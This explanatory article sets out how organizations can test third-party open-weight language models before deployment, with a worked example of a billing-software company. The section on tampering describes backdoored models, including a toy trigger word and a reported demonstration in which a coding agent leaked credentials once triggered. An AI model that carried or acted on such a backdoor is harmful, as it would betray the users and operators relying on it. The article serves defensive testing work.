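# Behavioral acceptance testing of third-party AI models before deployment

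## What is an acceptance test for an outside model?

A behavioral acceptance test is a fixed set of checks that an AI model must pass before an organization uses it in a product. The idea comes from purchasing, where a buyer tries the goods against an agreed list before signing for them. Here, the organization tests a language model that someone else trained, mostly by sending it prompts and judging the answers.

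An acceptance test is used to decide whether to accept one model for one use, while a benchmark, which may use the same prompts, is used to rank models against each other. Whoever runs an acceptance test therefore has to set the passing score beforehand, and may still accept a bad model or reject a good one. A stricter passing score makes the first error rarer and the second more common.

Acceptance tests are needed most for open-weight models, whose makers publish the learned parameters (the weights) for anyone to download, run and change. Maor (2026) writes in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* that companies adopt these models for lower costs, data privacy and greater control, and that many do so without addressing the risks.

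The example from here on is an invented company that sells billing software to small businesses. It wants one assistant that can answer customers' support questions and help its own programmers write code. It finds a promising mid-sized model, with 30 billion weights, on a model hub, a website where anyone may upload models. A volunteer known only by a username made it by training a well-known open model further on support conversations and code. The volunteer's page shows good scores but is vague about the training data. Another user has uploaded a compressed copy that would fit on the company's one graphics card, and both versions are free.

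### What is in the download

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment and adding it. Its weights are the billions of numbers that determine those predictions, and training sets them through a great many small adjustments. People test a model's behavior mainly because they can't tell just by looking at the weights whether it will refuse a dangerous request or write sound code.

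A model's weights run together with a tokenizer, a chat template and an inference engine. The tokenizer splits incoming text into fragments called tokens and gives each one a number, because the model computes only with numbers. It has to be the same tokenizer the model was trained with, since a different one would turn the same sentence into different numbers and make the answers incoherent. The chat template is a small program shipped with the model that turns a conversation into the exact text the model receives. It marks where the customer's message starts, where the assistant's reply should start, and where the company's standing instructions belong. The inference engine is the software that loads the weights and uses them to produce outputs. It also controls how randomly each token is chosen, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

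People define "the model" differently. A CircleID commentary includes the architecture (how the weights are connected), the weights and the code that runs the model. NVIDIA signs the weights, configuration files and tokenizer of models it publishes as one bundle. It is safer for a tester to treat all of these parts as the model, because the billing company's customers will only use the whole combination, and a pass with one template and engine is weak evidence of how the same weights will behave with others.

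### Who may have changed it

A modified model's base model is the original it was reportedly made from. The volunteer's version is a fine-tune, a model made by training an existing model further on new examples. Other hobbyists and companies make merges, which combine the weights of two or more models without further training. The compressed copy is a product of quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. Thirty billion weights take up 60 gigabytes at 16 bits each, but only 15 gigabytes at 4 bits. Quantization also rounds nearly every number in the file, so the compressed copy is not quite the model whose scores the volunteer posted.

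So at least three parties have handled the candidate before the company sees it: the base model's maker, the volunteer and the uploader of the compressed copy. Large companies also build on other developers' models. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* examines NVIDIA's Nemotron family, for example. Some Nemotron releases descend from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models, while others use weights from Meta's Llama or from NVIDIA itself, so the name alone does not establish which model a release came from. Provenance is the record of who made a model, what they made it from, and whether the file received matches the one published.

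A maker also cannot recall a faulty version. Open-weight release is difficult or impossible to reverse, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), and decentralized distribution makes a model's spread hard to track. If the base model's maker publishes a repaired version, the volunteer's fine-tune keeps the old flaw until the volunteer redoes the fine-tuning on the new version.

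### Testing a download and testing a service

The billing company could instead rent a model through a hosted service, sending prompts to a provider's computers and receiving answers. It could then run only black-box tests, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. It would also be testing any safeguards the provider had placed around the model. A company that keeps its weights closed can surround the model with content filters and controls every point of access, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* explains. When a hosted assistant declines a request, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter in front of it, and the customer often cannot tell which. If the provider later changes the model or the filter, an earlier pass no longer describes the system in use.

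A downloaded model file stays the same until someone replaces it, so the company can rerun the same test next year under the same settings. The company can also compare the fine-tune with its base model and run white-box tests, which examine a model's weights or internal activity as well as its outputs. But the download comes without the provider's filters. The law firm Cooley notes in *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) that hosted use means sending prompts and data to a third party, while a company that runs the model itself may lack the provider's promise to cover legal losses and its technical protections.

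When a company has a model's weights, others have had them too and may have retrained the model. According to the UK AI Security Institute, current methods for making safety training resist tampering fail after a few minutes of further training on a few dozen examples. Even if the base model's maker tested it for months and published every result, those results do not carry over to the volunteer's fine-tune, so the company has to test the version it will run.

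### Mistakes, careless changes and tampering

Testers look for faults with very different origins, and how well a test works depends a good deal on the fault's origin.

Honest mistakes happen when a model is packaged, downloaded or set up to run. For example, the uploader may attach an outdated chat template, the download may be cut off, or the inference engine may not fully support the model's architecture. These mistakes tend to degrade answers to most prompts, so a modest number of ordinary prompts will often expose them.

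A careless change has effects its author didn't intend. The volunteer wanted a more helpful support agent and got one, but the training also wore away the base model's tendency to refuse to help with fraud. *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Markovic, 2026) describes a joint paper in which Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its built-in protections without affecting its performance on tasks. A company that tests only whether the assistant does its job will miss this problem, so it has to test separately whether the model refuses what it should.

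Deliberate tampering differs from both because the author expects a test and prepares for it. It usually takes the form of a backdoor, which is behavior planted in a model that appears only under a condition the author chose, called the trigger. For example, someone could train a support model to answer in French whenever a message contains the word "marigold" and to behave normally otherwise. Answering in French is harmless, but a harmful backdoor works the same way. A trigger can also be a longer phrase, a topic, a date, or a setting such as running inside a coding tool.

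Researchers describe a backdoor with two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the trigger produces the intended behavior. If a tester who knows the trigger word "marigold" sends 200 messages containing it and the model replies in French to 196 of them, the rate is 98 percent. Clean accuracy is how well the model does on inputs without the trigger. If the same model answers 820 of 1,000 ordinary questions correctly, its clean accuracy is 82 percent. If the untouched base model also scores 82 percent, a tester who has never heard of "marigold" sees only the matching scores and passes the model.

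Harmful versions exist, at least as demonstrations. Markovic reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery planted a backdoor in a small open model. When the model was run through Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, it handed over a project's credentials once it met its trigger. "Almost nothing you run today would notice," the researchers wrote of such a model in a company's systems. This is the case the billing company should worry about, since its programmers' assistant would work in projects that contain such credentials.

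A test result seldom reveals the cause of a fault. A strange answer could come from a broken template, a clumsy merge or an attacker. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a study of hidden edits to model weights, notes that an unusual output does not by itself identify a model's origin or show that anyone acted maliciously. The company can reject the model without knowing the cause, but it needs to know the cause to repair the fault, because a new template would fix a template error but not a backdoor.

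### The Microsoft and NVIDIA paper

The joint paper is one of the most direct recent statements of what a company takes on when it uses someone else's weights. In *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*, an October 16 post on Microsoft's security blog, Scovetta (2026) introduced the paper as a shared set of risk definitions, evaluations and controls. "Weight openness alone does not determine an AI system's risk," the two companies write in a passage that Markovic quotes; the risk also depends on the use and on the safeguards around the model.

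An organization that runs an open-weight model has to supply those safeguards itself. Closed models frequently come with guardrails and security monitoring from the provider, whereas open-weight models often come as just the model files. Anyone who has the files can alter or remove the safety behavior, so the provider's protections "are no longer universally enforceable."

The paper sorts the risks into five categories, with 30 more specific types beneath them:

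- cybersecurity
- data protection
- content
- human and AI interaction
- bias

The billing company's plan involves all five. Its assistant will write code, read customers' invoices, write replies in the company's name, deal with people who may trust it too much, and possibly serve some customers worse than others. Coding problems alone would not test most of this.

Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to "establish provenance before behavior" by using a cryptographic signature to confirm that the file they received matches the one published. They recommend this order because "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." A model that gives a thousand good answers could be the genuine model, a near copy, or a copy with a trigger nobody has typed yet. If a model comes without a signature, the company should record its integrity as an open risk.

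That seems right, but provenance has limits too. Tools that trace a model's ancestry don't show that it behaves well, according to *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*. A perfect signature from the volunteer would prove that the file is the volunteer's, but the company would still know nothing about the volunteer. When the publisher is unknown, provenance establishes less, so the company has to rely more on behavioral tests, including for some assurances they cannot provide.

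NVIDIA has since turned the joint work into software called Model Risk Bench, released on December 1, 2026. It includes risk definitions, evaluation methods and further-training techniques, as the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *助力AI管控* (2026). Users are meant to evaluate a model, train protections into it, and evaluate it again. Cisco contributed models and tools for securing code, handling personal data and tracing a model's origin. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, is building monitors with NVIDIA that check internal activity for signs of harmful intent. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this routine because it also sells products for running the finished model, though that isn't a reason to reject the routine.

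### What a real checklist asks

An organization without research staff usually decides whether to accept a model by working through a checklist. The University of Oxford's *Use Open-Source AI models safely* is a good example, written for people who want to use open-source models with university data or connect them to internal systems.

An acceptance test begins well before anyone prompts the model. Staff check whether the publisher is a credible organization or person with a traceable history, which base model this one derives from, whether the maker disclosed the training data, and whether the licence permits the intended use. High download numbers are not evidence of safety. Oxford wants staff to record the exact version and never let a live system fetch the "latest" one, since an update can change behavior. It prefers safetensors, a file format that reduces the risk of hidden code running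 when the model loads, and treats several older formats as higher risk. After the download, staff compare the files' checksums (short fingerprints computed from the contents) with the published ones and discard the files if they differ. They also scan for malicious code and search incident databases for the model's whole family.

Behavior comes next. Oxford asks for a defined set of test prompts in place of casual trying-out, and for saved prompts and results. The set should cover:

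- prompt injection, in which text the model processes contains instructions meant to hijack it
- jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its refusals
- unsafe output, invented facts, bias and leaks of sensitive data
- misuse that reflects the intended use

Staff should first run the model in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment with no real credentials, sensitive data or route to internal systems. Before approving the model, they check that they can trace where it came from and what it was trained on, that it has behaved acceptably in realistic tests, including adversarial ones, and that it has a named owner, a documented version and a review date. If any of these checks fails, the process pauses.

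Only one of the fifteen headed checks on the list involves running structured tests and judging the answers. Oxford doesn't say how many prompts to use or set a passing score, and it leaves the person filling in the form to decide what "acceptably" means. The question about origins is stricter and would stop a great many open models, because few makers publish their training data in full. It would also stop the billing company, because the volunteer's page names a base model but not the source of the support conversations, and Oxford's instruction for that answer is "Do not proceed".

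## Does the model run as its publisher intended?

Suppose the volunteer explains where the support conversations came from, so the billing company can continue. Its programmers load the compressed copy, ask ten ordinary questions and get rambling answers to four. They can't conclude much about the model yet, because a fault in the surrounding software can also make good weights produce bad answers.

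Such faults can take a while to spot, because the software often keeps running. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) covers bugs in five engines. Over 35 percent of these bugs caused no crash, and their symptoms included garbled characters, incoherent text, repetition and answers of odd length. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler case, in which the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 on a common benchmark fell by nearly 30 percent on vLLM, a popular engine. Given a word problem about a sandwich order, the model answered $29 on the reference software and $100 on vLLM, with equally neat working. vLLM gave no warning, and developers spent months looking for the cause in the wrong places.

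### Faults in the text the model reads

Makers train a chat model on conversations in one fixed layout, and the chat template reproduces that layout. If the template is missing or wrong, the model may continue the customer's message instead of answering it, or answer in a form the product can't use. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) compared how models screened job applicants with and without their own templates. Llama 3.1 8B gave valid answers 62 percent of the time without its template and 78 percent with it. For Gemma 2 2B, the rate rose from 29 percent without the template to 58 percent with it.

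But a template doesn't always help. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), which tried to reproduce earlier results, applying the chat template lowered the maths accuracy of all six models. The thing to check is therefore whether the layout matches the one the publisher used. A tester can have the software print the finished text for a short conversation and compare it with the publisher's written specification. Even the template in an official download may be wrong. One user's report, *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, lists places where the template shipped with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b departs from OpenAI's own specification, mostly around tool calls. (An attacker can also alter a template on purpose, which takes other checks to find.)

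Templates also insert special tokens, such as one that marks the start of the text. The model gets two start tokens if the template and the engine both add one, and none if neither does. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran the same weights on five engines and found that one, Ollama, added a start token even to text they had already formatted. When they removed it, Llama 3.1 8B's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose by 8.34 percentage points. The extra token made no difference to Qwen3 4B, whose template has no start token. This fault is obvious in the list of token numbers that the engine feeds to the model, but nobody would notice it from reading a few answers.

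A mismatched tokenizer is usually a packaging mistake. For instance, the volunteer might have added tokens during fine-tuning, and the uploader of the compressed copy might have included the base model's tokenizer instead of the volunteer's. If the two tokenizers differ only partly, the mismatch may affect only accented names, currency signs or code indentation. The billing company can run some invoices and source code through both tokenizers and compare the token IDs.

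A chat model ends its answer by producing a stop token. If the engine is configured with the wrong stop token, the answer continues until it reaches a length limit, often with an invented next question from the customer. Engines record why each answer ended, so testers can ask ordinary questions that need only short answers and count how many answers ended at the limit.

### One template fault from start to finish

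Kimi K2 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a reputation for good tool calls. A tool call is structured text that a model outputs to trigger an action in other software, such as looking up an invoice. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that an engineer ran Kimi K2 on vLLM and sent it Moonshot's standard set of 4,000 test requests. The vLLM copy made 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 from Moonshot's own service on the same set.

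Two of the causes lay in the text that reached the model:

| Place in the text | What Kimi K2 should receive | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| After the user's latest message | A marker that opens the assistant's turn, the word "assistant", and a marker after which the reply begins | Nothing; the text stopped at the end of the user's message |
| In an earlier assistant turn that held only a tool call | The same opening, then directly the marker that begins the tool calls | The same opening, then the stray characters `[{'type': 'text', 'text': ''}]`, then the marker that begins the tool calls |

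Without the opening of a reply, the model had no cue to answer as the assistant. It continued the conversation in plain text even when a request should have led to, say, an invoice lookup. The engineer found the cause by building the text outside vLLM and sending it in directly, which made most of the failures disappear. As a security measure, vLLM passes a template only the settings that the template's code names explicitly. Kimi K2's template accepted the setting that adds the opening but didn't name it, so vLLM dropped the setting without reporting an error.

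The stray characters appeared because vLLM converted an empty message into a one-item list, and the template, which could handle only plain text, inserted the list into the conversation as if somebody had typed it.

Another fault was in the tool-call parser, the code that extracts tool calls from a model's output. Kimi K2's calls have labels in the form "functions.search:2". When a conversation contained labels from another system, the model sometimes wrote "search:2" instead, and the parser discarded the entire call, even if the rest was correct. Moonshot's own service rewrites old labels before passing them to the model, but the download doesn't include this step.

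Even after Moonshot corrected its files, including the template, the vLLM copy did not match Moonshot's own service. It made about 1,000 valid calls out of 1,325 attempts, and some of the failures were calls to tools that the request hadn't offered. Moonshot's service blocks those calls with a component that restricts what the model can output, and vLLM had no equivalent.

The main repair changed the model's configuration file, so a company that downloaded Kimi K2 earlier keeps the fault until it downloads the new version. But Oxford advises never letting a live system fetch the latest version automatically. A company can follow that advice and still get the repair only if somebody reads the publisher's change notes and reruns the acceptance test before updating.

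### Faults in the settings

Sampling settings control how the engine picks each token, and an engine fills in its own defaults for any the user leaves out. Ollama's defaults included a penalty on repeating earlier tokens, which harms step-by-step maths because the same numbers keep recurring. When Pape and colleagues switched it off, the GSM8K score of DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, a small reasoning model, rose by 11.67 points. With both the penalty and the extra start token in place, the model had scored 61.87 percent on Ollama, against 78.47 percent on the reference software. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* likewise attributes a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores that users reported to wrong sampling settings. The remedy is to set every value explicitly and log what the engine actually used.

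The context length is the most text a model can take in at once. Hosts and engines sometimes set it below what the model supports, and *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that it varies between hosts. When it is set too low, the model loses part of a long contract but still answers short questions well. Limits on output length also cause failures. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks models and hosts, compared hosts of the open model GLM-5.2 with a copy it ran itself. On hard science questions, the most restrictive hosts scored at most half as high as that copy because they cut the model off before it finished reasoning. To catch these faults, a tester can ask about details from the beginning, middle and end of the longest document the product will handle, and count the answers that break off.

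Quantization does the most harm in long answers, where one wrong token early on can throw off everything after it. Moonshot AI tests for this with AIME 2025, a competition maths exam that needs long reasoning, because shorter benchmarks don't show the damage. The advertised bit count isn't a reliable guide to accuracy. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that two hosts advertising the same quantization could differ sharply in accuracy. The billing company would do better to rent a larger machine for a day, run the volunteer's full-size version there, and compare its answers with the compressed copy's, using the same long questions and the same engine for both.

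### The same model from different hosts

Hosting companies make these mistakes too. Moonshot AI built a public test, the *K2 Vendor Verifier*, after users complained that Kimi K2's tool calls worked well on some services and badly on others. Moonshot's 4,000 requests come from this test, which compares a host's responses with those of Moonshot's own service and produces two scores.

The trigger score measures whether the host's copy calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's. Precision is the share of the host's tool-calling requests on which Moonshot's service also called a tool. Recall is the share of Moonshot's tool-calling requests on which the host's copy also called one. The score combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). The repaired vLLM copy had a precision of 81.96 percent and a recall of 85.24 percent, for a score of 83.57 percent. The schema score is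 the share of attempted calls that fit the required format, which for vLLM was 1,007 of 1,325, or 76 percent.

The outputs of Moonshot's own service vary between runs. Repeated runs averaged a trigger score of 84 percent, with a low of 82.71, so Moonshot accepts anything above 80. In its November 15, 2025 results for the September version of Kimi K2, most hosts scored above that threshold. Nebius scored 50.60 percent and attempted 644 tool calls, compared with 1,274 by Moonshot's service. Groq scored 69.52 percent, although all its calls were well formed. Baseten, AtlasCloud and Together scored above 80 percent, but more than a quarter of their calls were malformed.

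Those failures need different repairs. A host with malformed calls can force the output to follow the format, while a host whose copy calls tools at the wrong moments probably has a template or settings fault. Moonshot's standard is the service it sells, which has extra components, so a host could run the weights faithfully and still lose points. The comparison is still right for a customer who wants Kimi K2 to behave as it does at Moonshot. Half the requests are public, and EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* packages them for anyone to run.

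OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has the longest public record. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports a comparison in which Artificial Analysis ran the model 32 times on AIME 2025 at each host. Six hosts had a median score of 93.3 percent, while CompactifAI, which sells heavily compressed models, had 36.7 percent. Microsoft's Azure scored 80 percent because it was running an old version of vLLM that ignored the setting for how long the model should reason, so every request ran at "medium" instead of "high". Microsoft fixed this, and within days its score matched the leaders'.

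By late 2026 Artificial Analysis had moved to a broader index of tool calls, hard questions and long documents, with its own copy of the model as the reference. Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists 15 hosts, and the order has changed a good deal:

| Host | AIME 2025 score, first report (August 2025) | AIME 2025 score, August 20, 2025 | Accuracy as a share of the reference, late 2026 |
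|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% | 104% |
| Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% | 97% |
| Google Vertex | not listed | 83.3% | 78% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% | 90% |
| Together AI | 93.3% | 93.3% | 81% |

The tests differ, so a drop from one column to the next doesn't prove that a host got worse. Tool calls account for some of the spread. On that part of the index, some hosts scored 22 percent, while the reference scored 37. Large gaps aren't inevitable, since Artificial Analysis found that most hosts of another open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, were statistically level with its own copy.

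A buyer can't judge a host's accuracy by its price. Across six open models, He and colleagues found almost no correlation between the two (a median of +0.05, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Accuracy can also vary by task. One host's copy of Llama 3.3 70B was close to normal on knowledge questions but severely degraded on multi-step reasoning. When they repeated their measurements over 43 days, some of the hosts they had picked as the best value dropped out, mostly because of rate limits or withdrawal and occasionally because quality fell. The billing company would have to test a host on its own kind of task and retest it periodically.

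### Faults that the publisher missed

A publisher's own service can develop faults as well. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude complained of worse answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the trouble first looked like normal variation but came from three separate bugs. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system picked lower-quality responses too often. Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice the problems. The bugs were intermittent, which helps to explain the delay, since a fault that ruins one answer in a hundred hardly changes an average score over a few hundred questions.

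The problem recurred in spring 2026, this time in the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding assistant to three changes. One of them introduced a bug in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The software was supposed to delete the model's earlier reasoning once, but it kept doing so at every turn, which made the assistant forgetful and repetitive. The bug got past code reviews, automated tests and Anthropic's own daily use.

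Another change added an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of internal testing found no problem with it, but a broader set of evaluations, run after users complained, showed a 3 percent drop. Anthropic writes that neither its internal use nor its evaluations "initially reproduced the issues identified". The model's weights did not cause any of these problems. This is a reason for the billing company to run part of the acceptance test inside the finished product, under its real standing instructions, and to include a conversation that a customer leaves and resumes after lunch.

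### What to check first

The best first check is to try to reproduce a score the publisher has reported. This tests the template, tokens, settings and engine together, so the company doesn't have to guess beforehand which of them is wrong.

1. Run the base model on a benchmark for which its maker gives both a score and the settings. vLLM's *Kimi K2 Thinking* shows how useful this can be, since it prints the launch command alongside the GSM8K score it should produce, about 94 percent.
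2. If the score falls short, compare the finished text and token numbers with the publisher's, then the sampling settings, the reasons answers ended and the context length. If everything matches, run the same questions on Hugging Face Transformers, the library that developers commonly use as a reference.
3. Swap in the volunteer's fine-tune at full size and compare it with the posted scores. Then do the same with the compressed copy.
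4. Test what the benchmark left out, especially long documents and tool calls over several turns. Fireworks AI's *The Benchmark Gap*, a hosting company's account of its own tests, puts most subtle problems in those longer tasks.

The compute needed depends on the benchmark. GSM8K has 1,319 short problems, while Moonshot AI's full 2026 suite for a much larger model took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics cards each.

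If the base model misses its published score by more than the ordinary variation between runs, something in the company's run differs from the publisher's. The company may have marked the answers by a different rule, or the publisher may have left out a setting that matters, so the shortfall doesn't show what differs and isn't evidence of bad weights or tampering. Such omissions are common in research. Pape and colleagues examined 2,257 papers that ran models locally and released no code, and found that only 36 percent named the engine. Different wording in the output isn't a sign of a fault either. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), changing a single component inside one engine altered the text on 39 to 55 percent of prompts.

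If the base model reproduces its score and the fine-tune doesn't, the company's setup is probably sound, and the more likely causes are the volunteer's files or claims. It therefore makes sense to test the base model first, even though the company never plans to use it.

A matching score is good evidence only for the parts of the system that the benchmark used. A maths test doesn't exercise the tool-call parser, and a model with a backdoor could match the published score exactly. Once the scores match, the company should run its safety tests with the same engine and settings. When Pape and colleagues changed only the engine, the success rate of jailbreaks against one model moved by 8.9 percentage points.

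## How can outputs be compared when they vary from run to run?

If the volunteer's full-size model reproduces its posted scores, the billing company has a run it trusts and can save the model's answers to a fixed set of prompts as reference outputs. Whenever it later changes something, such as the engine version, the template or the number of bits per weight, it sends the same prompts again and compares the new answers with the saved ones. Programmers call this regression testing. With most software, a different output means that the change altered something, but a language model can answer the same prompt differently even when nobody has changed anything.

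### Why the same prompt gives different text

Some of the variation is deliberate, because engines usually pick tokens partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the engine always picks the most probable token, so the answer should be the same every time.

A model's output often varies between runs even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from Thinking Machines Lab, describes sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at that setting. The model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then diverged when giving Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

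The differences begin with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,230. But adding the two 4s first gives 1,230 + 8, which rounds to 1,240.

Thinking Machines Lab traced the variation among the 80 answers to batching. An engine processes many users' requests together, and its arithmetic routines split up their sums differently depending on how many requests are in the batch. A customer's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. Rounding alone doesn't explain the variation, because a graphics card that repeats the same calculation in the same order gets the same result. When the researchers switched to routines that add in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

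Hardware has a similar effect. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. For one small reasoning model, accuracy on the AIME 2024 maths exam had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the combinations. AIME has only 30 questions a year, so three changed answers move the score by ten points. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent, but in another run it gave "know" 46.64 percent and "have" 46.65 percent. Reasoning models are especially prone to such swaps because their long answers contain many near-ties. Doing the arithmetic with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones removed almost all the variation.

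The engines vLLM and SGLang now have deterministic modes, which are meant to give a request the same output whatever else the server is doing. vLLM's *Batch invariance* lists debugging and testing among the uses. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that these modes took between 1.67 and 10.3 times the normal time per token, while its own method took between 1.04 and 1.17 times. The modes also don't work for every model. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested two setups of each engine's mode. Three of the four setups passed every comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, but all four produced some mismatches with Gemma 3 4B in every kind of test, including the one that varied only the batch.

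The billing company can probably accept a slow mode for a few thousand test prompts, once it has checked that the mode works for its model. A cheaper option is to send the prompts one at a time to an otherwise idle machine, with reuse of earlier computations switched off. Either way, it should also run the trusted model twice under normal load and count how many answers differ. After a later change, the company needs to explain the differences only if there are more of them than there were between those two runs.

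### Comparing the text or the probabilities

The strictest comparison is an exact match, in which the new text must equal the saved text character for character. This test fails for ordinary answers. When Xin and colleagues ran a Qwen3 model on 1,319 school maths problems at three levels of load, the text changed on 790 problems but the final answer changed on only 33, and accuracy stayed between 93.7 and 94.0 percent. An exact match would have flagged 60 percent of the answers even though the model had not changed. Exact matching still suits outputs with only one acceptable form, such as an invoice total or the token numbers the engine feeds to the model.

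A tester can instead compare the probabilities behind the text. The tester gives both models the same saved answer and records the probability each assigns to every possible next token at each position. Because the saved answer is fixed, an early difference between the models doesn't change the text on which later predictions are based. Modular's *Logit comparison* describes this kind of check, against a trusted reference implementation, as an alternative to judging whether the text looks plausible.

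The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If P(x) is the reference model's probability for token x and Q(x) is the new model's, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x)),

where the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. Here is an invented example with three possible tokens after "Your invoice is":

| Next token | Reference, P | Compressed copy, Q | P × ln(P / Q) |
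|---|---|---|---|
| due | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.108 |
| overdue | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.045 |
| paid | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.041 |

The KL divergence at this position is about 0.023; identical probabilities would give zero. The tester averages the divergence over all positions. Both models would still write "due" at temperature zero, so KL divergence can reveal a shift that hasn't yet changed any text.

No single divergence value separates a good copy from a bad one. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 open models with their originals. For copies of one model tested on the same texts, a lower KL divergence almost always meant fewer changed token choices. Across different models and texts, a lower KL divergence went with more changed choices in 10.8 percent of pairs. Total variation, which is half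 the sum of the absolute differences between P and Q (0.10 in the invoice example), gave the wrong order in only 1.3 percent. It is also easier to interpret, because its average over a text roughly equals the share of positions where the top choice changes.

Neither measure shows whether a change does harm. Felicio found that two copies of Gemma 3 4B, both made by deleting weights, had the same KL divergence on maths problems, but one lost 33.3 points of accuracy while the other gained 4.8. KL divergence is therefore most useful for comparing the compressed copy with the full-size model, where the company wants no difference. The volunteer changed the base model's probabilities on purpose, so a large divergence from the base model is expected and could come from better support answers or from lost refusals.

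The method also needs the complete probabilities, which hosted services rarely return, and it takes a lot of disk space. According to the README for one such tool, which Debian distributes, the saved file for a standard test text is 11 GiB for Llama 2 and 37 GiB for Llama 3.

### What an unchanged average hides

Comparing task scores is a looser test, since it checks only whether each answer is right. Harmless changes in wording don't affect the scores, but the average can stay the same while many individual answers change.

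In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) tested six ways of compressing models by quantization on seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by at most 2 percent, but up to 13.6 percent of answers "flipped" from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In a separate test of two-turn conversations, which GPT-4 graded, compressed models with many flips did significantly worse than the originals.

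Gains nearly cancel losses, even though there are more ways to be wrong than right. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to the model's margin, the gap in probability between its best and second-best options. Margins are smaller on questions the model gets wrong, so a small disturbance changes those answers more often. One 4-bit copy of Llama 2 70B changed 5.0 percent of the original's right answers on a multiple-choice test and 13.2 percent of its wrong ones. Suppose the original had 600 right and 400 wrong. The copy would lose 30 right answers and change about 53 wrong ones. Since one of the three other options is correct, at least a third of those 53, or about 18, would become right. The score would fall by about one percentage point, although 48 answers had switched between right and wrong.

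*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) found the same pattern on a larger scale, across 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The typical share of flips was about five times the typical change in score. In 128 of the 145 comparisons where the two scores were identical, the models got different questions right. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that updating a model also turns some right answers wrong, even when the average score improves.

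Scores also depend on how the tester extracts the final answer from the model's output. Singh changed only the extraction rule for one model, and its score on the GSM8K maths problems rose from 23.2 to 56.6 percent on identical outputs. The company should therefore save the extraction rule along with the reference outputs.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) argue in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that flips prove less than they seem to, because the rounding described above also causes them in unmodified models. They add that a drop of 1 or 2 percent isn't necessarily negligible, and that accuracy can reveal much smaller losses with the right statistics. The two papers answer different questions. A company that needs the compressed copy to behave exactly like the original should count flips, while one that only needs it to be as good should test whether the losses outnumber the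 gains.

### Testing whether the losses outnumber the gains

That test compares the models prompt by prompt. Suppose the billing company gives 1,000 support questions to the full-size model and to the compressed copy:

| | Compressed copy right | Compressed copy wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Full-size model right** | 825 | 45 |
| **Full-size model wrong** | 20 | 110 |

The score falls from 87.0 to 84.5 percent, a drop of 2.5 points. The 935 questions on which the models agree give no information about which is better. If the two were equally good, each of the other 65 would be like a coin toss, as likely to be a gain as a loss. McNemar's test, from 1947, measures how far the split is from even. With b losses and c gains, its statistic is

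(b − c)² / (b + c) = (45 − 20)² / 65 = 625 / 65 ≈ 9.6.

A value that high would occur by chance about twice in 1,000 trials (p ≈ 0.002), so the compressed copy is very probably worse on questions like these. Kübler and colleagues recommend an exact version that tests only for losses. Here, that means calculating the probability of getting 45 or more heads in 65 fair tosses, which is about 0.0013.

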